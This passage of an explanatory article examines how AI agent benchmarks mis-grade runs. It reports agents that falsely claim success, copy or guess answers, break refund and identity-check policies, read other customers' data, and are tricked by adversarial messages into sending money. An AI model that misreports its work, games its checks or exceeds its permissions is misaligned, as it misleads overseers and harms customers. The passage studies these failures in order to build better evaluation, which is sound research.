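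Requiring repeated success on the same task has a similar effect. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest average over three rounds, at 83.3%. When only tasks passed in all three rounds counted, it scored 73.5% and fell to sixth, behind systems with lower averages but steadier results.

### Two opposite corrections to SWE-bench Verified

Two studies have corrected the grading of SWE-bench Verified, each using 30 leading submissions. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests and regraded patches that had passed, while Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded patches that had failed.

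| | Stronger tests (SWE-ABS) | Looser tests (Aggarwal and Hu) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches regraded | 11,041 that had passed | 2,186 that had failed |
| Verdicts changed | 2,184 to fail | 1,331 to pass |
| Typical change per submission | 73 tasks fewer | 45 tasks more |
| Submissions that changed rank | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

Subtracting false passes from a submission's passes and adding false failures gives the number of correct patches only if both errors are judged by the same standard. These studies used different standards. Under SWE-ABS, a patch can lose its pass for skipping a detail the issue never mentions, as happened to the 25 Django patches that assumed a password would be text. The looser tests are meant to forgive that kind of omission. Adding the two corrections would leave a typical submission with 28 fewer solved tasks, a drop of 5.6 points, but it would apply a strict standard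 to patches that originally passed and a lenient one to those that originally failed.

Both figures are also likely too high. SWE-ABS probably rejects some patches that are consistent with the issue, and Aggarwal and Hu describe their gains as an upper limit. The newly accepted patches have not been run against the stronger tests. If those tests rejected a fifth of them, as they did with the patches that originally passed, the gain would fall from 45 tasks to 36.

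A sound correction for both problems would need one set of tests per task, with the unstated requirements removed and the missing cases added. Researchers could then run every patch on those tests, whether it had originally passed or failed.

With the looser tests, every submission gained between 33 and 60 tasks. A uniform gain of 33 would have raised every score without changing the ranking. The differences in gain moved submissions by up to 10 places because the leaderboard was crowded.

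### Retrying until the grader accepts

An agent's developer can run it several times on each task and keep the first result that a grader accepts. A benchmark does something similar when it reports pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. Each extra attempt is another chance to solve the task, but if the grader is imperfect, it is also another chance of a false pass.

Let p be the probability that one attempt is correct. The grader accepts a correct attempt with probability p(1 − b) and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)a. If the attempts are independent, the first accepted result is correct with probability

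p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a],

however many attempts it took. For an agent with p = 20%, the rates a = 8.5% and b = 24% make this 69%. After 20 attempts, the grader has accepted something on 99% of such tasks, but only about 69% of the tasks have a correct result. Further attempts cannot raise that limit. For an agent with p = 5%, it is 32%.

Real benchmarks mix tasks that an agent can often solve with tasks it never can. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and no chance of solving another 50, and the grader has the same error rates.

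| Attempts allowed per task | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| 10 | 46 | 33 | 21 |

Going from three attempts to ten raises the reported score from 55% to 79%, but only 6 of the 24 added results are correct. Most of the extra attempts go to tasks the agent cannot solve, where any result the grader accepts is wrong. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, three attempts is the best choice here.

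These numbers depend on the grader's mistakes being independent from one attempt to the next. A fixed set of tests will reject the same wrong patch every time, so an agent that repeats one mistake gains nothing by retrying, but one that varies its approach is more likely to submit a wrong patch that the tests accept.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *Inference Scaling fLaws* using two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Weaker models produced more false passes and could not match a sufficiently strong model's first-attempt accuracy, however many times they retried. When the researchers penalized wrong solutions, the best number of attempts could be below ten.

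The same problem arises when developers train an agent on runs that a grader has accepted. None of the 12 model judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were wrong. Collecting more runs would produce a larger training set with the same share of bad examples. Checking a sample of the accepted runs by hand or with stronger tests would at least show how large that share is.

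## What the end state does not show about the run

Two runs that leave the same final state get the same verdict, even if only one of the agents behaved acceptably. A grader can therefore grade the result correctly and still pass a run its owner would object to. The table gives six ways this could happen in the invented shop.

| What the agent did | Why the run still passes |
|---|---|
| Copied an answer: asked to add up a month's invoices, it found the total on a web page | The total matches the reference |
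| Skipped a required step: it refunded 80 dollars without checking who was asking | The gift card has the right balance |
| Read without permission: it opened three other customers' accounts while looking for order 1001 | Reading changes no record |
| Undid a change: it cancelled order 1002 by mistake, then restored it | Order 1002 has its original status |
| Made a false report: it said the 80 dollars would take five days to arrive, though gift-card refunds are immediate | The database is right and the message contains "80" |
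| Did work its owner would not accept: it fixed the refund software by pasting the same 40 lines into six files | The tests pass |

An undone change can still do harm, for instance if the warehouse unpacked order 1002 before the agent restored it.

### Answers copied, recalled or guessed

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) asks agents for exact figures from 1,435 scanned volumes of US government accounts. The agent has to find the right volume in a Dropbox folder, read the page and report one number, and a program checks only that number. Web search was off, but agents could still reach the internet from the command line, so the researchers inspected all 27 passing attempts that had contacted an outside site. In 13 of them, the agent had taken its figures from a statute, the benchmark's own materials or another copy of a volume. The researchers changed those 13 to failures,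 which removed about 1.5% of the 844 original passes.

Four of Grok 4.7's 38 passing answers contained figures that appeared in none of its tool results, so the model may have recalled or guessed them. Tambi and colleagues still count these answers as passes. Guessing seldom works on this benchmark because most answers must be almost exact. In 36 attempts, Grok gave a number before reading any page, and most of those numbers were far off.

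The benchmark is meant to test whether agents can search an archive and read scans. An agent that finds the figure elsewhere has not shown that it can do either, though a user who only wants the figure may not care which copy it came from. The researchers point out that limiting the sites agents can reach would stop them from finding the figure elsewhere, but agents could still recall answers from training, as OpenAI suspected on SWE-bench Verified.

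Sediqin and colleagues look for unearned answers by tracing where each correct value came from. A value counts as earned if it appears in the output of a command the agent ran or in material the agent was allowed to copy. If the agent typed the value with no visible source, a model judge votes three times on whether the agent should have computed it. In a clinical task from Agents' Last Exam, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a value it was supposed to compute but that the prompt already stated.

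On that benchmark, the method found unearned answers in 1 of 22 passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers checked all 63 of these verdicts for two of the five agents, including those on failed runs, and agreed with every one. But a missing calculation does not prove that the agent cheated, since a strong model might do a short sum without running any code. The method also usually misses invented values that pass through a script. When the researchers planted correct answers in clean runs, it caught 36 of the 38 that had no source but only 2 of the 45 that were written by executed code.

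### Rules broken on the way to a correct result

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for broken rules behind passes on τ-bench. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then read each transcript together with the policy and the expected result. A pass counted only if the agent met six requirements:

- Its actions followed the policy.
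- Its statements about the policy were true.
- The data it reported matched what its tools had returned.
- It had taken the actions it claimed to have taken.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it could not.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Success rate with all six requirements | Share of passes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
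| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Most of these violations were in what the agent said rather than what it did. The researchers read all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had rejected and sorted the violations by type. Actions that broke the policy made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral. Nearly all the others were false statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions. The percentages fit counts of 13, 14 and 23 forbidden actions. Even if each occurred in a different run, they would affect only about 11%, 15% and 29% of the three models' airline passes.

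False statements matter to a customer, but the range of 27% to 78% is not a rate of skipped identity checks. The six requirements also count equally, so an agent loses a pass for misstating a minor rule just as it does for issuing a forbidden refund. The researchers read the rejected passes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections. That check measures how often the judge raised a false alarm, but not how many violations it missed.

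In Cao and colleagues' formal model, whether a customer has proved her identity is a temporary fact about the session, not part of the database. Their results give some evidence that improper access to customers' data was rare, because all three models scored perfectly on referring to the right customer's account and on not exposing personal data, but those scores do not cover every record that an agent opened.

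Some runs passed by accident. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out. If the policy forbade the action, the unchanged database would match the goal and the run would pass.

### False reports of success

An agent that leaves the wrong state may still tell the user that everything is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted such claims in 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench by eight models. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming that some action was complete. In another 753 (44%), it admitted that it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a person or was still asking for permission. The rest were ambiguous.

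The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was just under half in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Being checked may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that the telecom tasks yielded only 15 cases and differ from the others in more than one way.

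Some of the 616 claims may be true, because Advani treats the benchmark's verdict as the truth. When the grader rejects correct work, an accurate report of success counts as false. Sediqin and colleagues partly guard against this by running the grader again on the saved work and counting a claim as false only if the failure recurs, but the grader can still repeat a mistake. On Terminal-Bench, they found false claims of success in 63% of failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 31% of those by its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

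### Separating bad routes from unstable results

The same researchers counted how many recorded passes met four conditions: the benchmark's own grader passed the saved work again, the answer had a traceable source, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and the agent got a consistent result over five runs. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did.

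The table shows where the other passes dropped out.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Removed because regrading did not confirm them | 34 | 24 |
| Then removed because results varied over five runs | 16 | 66 |
| Then removed for an untraceable answer or a false claim | 15 | 14 |
| **Left** | **19** | **76** |

On Terminal-Bench, 66 of the 104 rejected passes were removed because the results were unstable. An agent that solves a task honestly in three runs out of five is unreliable, but it did nothing wrong in the runs that passed. Only the last group of removals concerns how the agent got its answer or what it said about it.

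That last group looks small partly because the researchers applied those checks last. Applied to all recorded passes, the check for a traceable source rejects 31 of 84 on Agents' Last Exam and 19 of 180 on Terminal-Bench, and the check for false claims rejects 7 and 12. Depending on how many passes fail both checks, problems with the route or the report affect 37% to 45% of passes on the first benchmark and 11% to 17% on the second. These figures are slightly high because a pass also fails the source check when there is nothing to trace, as happened with 9 of the 31 on Agents' Last Exam.

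Ten of the 34 passes that regrading did not confirm came from tasks whose grader could not run offline, so those rejections are not evidence about the agent either. The stability check is also lenient in one respect, because it requires the five repeat runs to agree only with each other, not with the original pass. One of the 19 surviving passes is from a task on which the agent scored zero in all five repeats.

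### Working code that a maintainer would not accept

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, has twice examined whether code that works is good enough to use. Its *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories, too few to give a reliable percentage of usable patches. Researchers picked one run at random for each task and judged by hand whether the project could merge the patch without substantial extra work. According to the update's summary, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of weak test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality.

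In the second, larger study, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Their merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's score, according to a summary on daily.dev.

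Maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches, though all of them pass the tests, so METR divides the agents' merge rates by 68%. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches on 20% of tasks, for example, the adjusted merge rate would be 29%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as unpredictable about an agent's patch as about a human one. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments, which a human contributor could do. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

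These faults are visible in the final state, since the maintainers needed only the patch to find them. According to The Decoder, many of the rejected patches did not fix the underlying problem. Better tests could catch those, but duplicated or unreadable code can pass any test, so someone has to read the code to find it.

### The case for grading the outcome

People usually object that checking the steps an agent took can reject valid alternatives. For instance, some graders require the agent's script to call a named simulation program, and Sediqin and colleagues note that the output could be correct without it. This objection is strong when the step is just how the designer happened to solve the task, but weak when the system's owner requires the step, as a bank requires an identity check, because an agent that skips it has done only part of the job.

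Zhang and colleagues point out that the trajectory is also easier to falsify than the end state, but this applies mainly to the agent's own messages. Tool calls and their results are much harder to fake if the environment records them where the agent can't edit them.

Model judges that read trajectories also make many mistakes. Advani asked five models, using several prompts, whether an agent had completed its task on τ²-bench, and measured how well their answers separated false claims of success from real successes. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Judges tended to believe confident closing messages, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed.

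If a company can review 10% of its agent's runs, choosing them at random would find about 10% of the false claims. The best judge found 13%. A simple classifier trained on the words in past runs found 72%, although half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. It did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

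Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The test compared false claims of success with admissions of failure, and the judges had to decide whether the task was complete. Every run had failed, so a perfect judge would have given the same answer each time and scored 0.5.

Judges may be more useful for narrower questions. GPT-5 had the policy and the expected result when it looked for specific violations on τ-bench, and people confirmed nearly all of its rejections of airline runs that had passed. Comparing a sentence with a written rule is easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded. The judges in Advani's study were also mostly older models.

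### Letting the state decide first

Zhang and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence by giving the state precedence. Their instructions for writing a grader come down to three rules:

1. If comparing the initial and final states can settle a requirement, that comparison decides.
2. If the requirement leaves no trace in the state, the grader reads the trajectory.
3. If neither can settle it, the grader declares the requirement unchecked and does not invent a test.

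In the refund task, the grader checks the database to see whether order 1001 is cancelled and whether the gift card holds 90 dollars. If the balance is still 10 dollars, the run fails even if the agent told the customer "your refund is complete". The grader uses the conversation only to check whether the customer confirmed the cancellation beforehand. On Terminal-Bench, these graders receive only the final files, so they could not check a rule that the agent must ask before deleting something. It is useful to state this limit openly so that readers know what a pass does not cover.

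State evidence takes precedence only for requirements about the state itself. If an agent cancels an order but tells the customer that it could not, it has met the requirement to cancel but not the requirement to report truthfully, so the grader has to test the two separately.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. With the rules above, a library of domain rules and a set of writing principles, agreement between one coding agent's graders and the official τ²-bench verdicts rose from 0.56 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from giving the state precedence.

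### Turning route rules into records

A benchmark author can often make a requirement about the trajectory checkable in the end state by having the environment log the relevant step. The banking tasks in τ²-bench already do this for identity checks, so the near-miss without the identity record failed the official grader. The table applies the idea to the shop.

| Requirement | What the environment records | What the grader checks |
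|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer before a refund | The customer, result and time of each identity check | A successful check for this customer precedes the refund |
| Read only this customer's data | Every account that the agent opens | No other account appears in the log |
| Get confirmation before cancelling | The customer's own click on a confirmation button | The click names order 1001 and precedes the cancellation |
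| Make no unrequested changes, even briefly | Every change, in a log that the agent cannot edit | The log contains only the expected changes |

These records are useful only if the agent can't write whatever it likes in them. A tool that stores "identity verified" whenever the agent calls it records only the agent's claim. A better tool would compare the date of birth the agent submits with the one on file. Even then, an agent that can read the file could copy the date without asking the customer, so the customer should enter it herself. The grader must also allow for legitimate exceptions. If the customer has already logged in with a password, the shop may not require another identity check, and a grader that requires one would reject correct work.

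The environment can also enforce a rule while recording it. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this with payment agents in a simulated bank. People in a public contest had written 4,371 messages or conversations to trick an agent into sending money, and Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models. In one condition, a program checked each transfer against a written policy before it could go ahead. At the levels where only certain recipients were allowed, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials without the program and in none of 69,297 with it. Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, but the result is based on executed transfers rather than anyone's opinion of the conversations. Of two model judges that also read the conversations, one identified 99.1% of the confirmed violations and the other only 64.4%.

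The program refused 187 transfers at those levels, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden. A refused transfer moves no money, so it appears in the log of decisions but not in the final balances. The benchmark therefore records requests, decisions and completed payments separately.

When software enforces a rule, the end state does not show whether the agent would have followed it unprompted. Suppose a shop's refund tool refuses to work until an identity check has succeeded. Every refund in the database then proves that a check took place, but one agent may verify the customer first, while another may try the refund, get an error and only then ask for her date of birth. Both runs would leave the same refund and identity records, and only the log would show the second agent's refused request. The difference may not matter to a shop that always enforces the rule, but a shop that relies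 on the agent to remember it should fail the second run.
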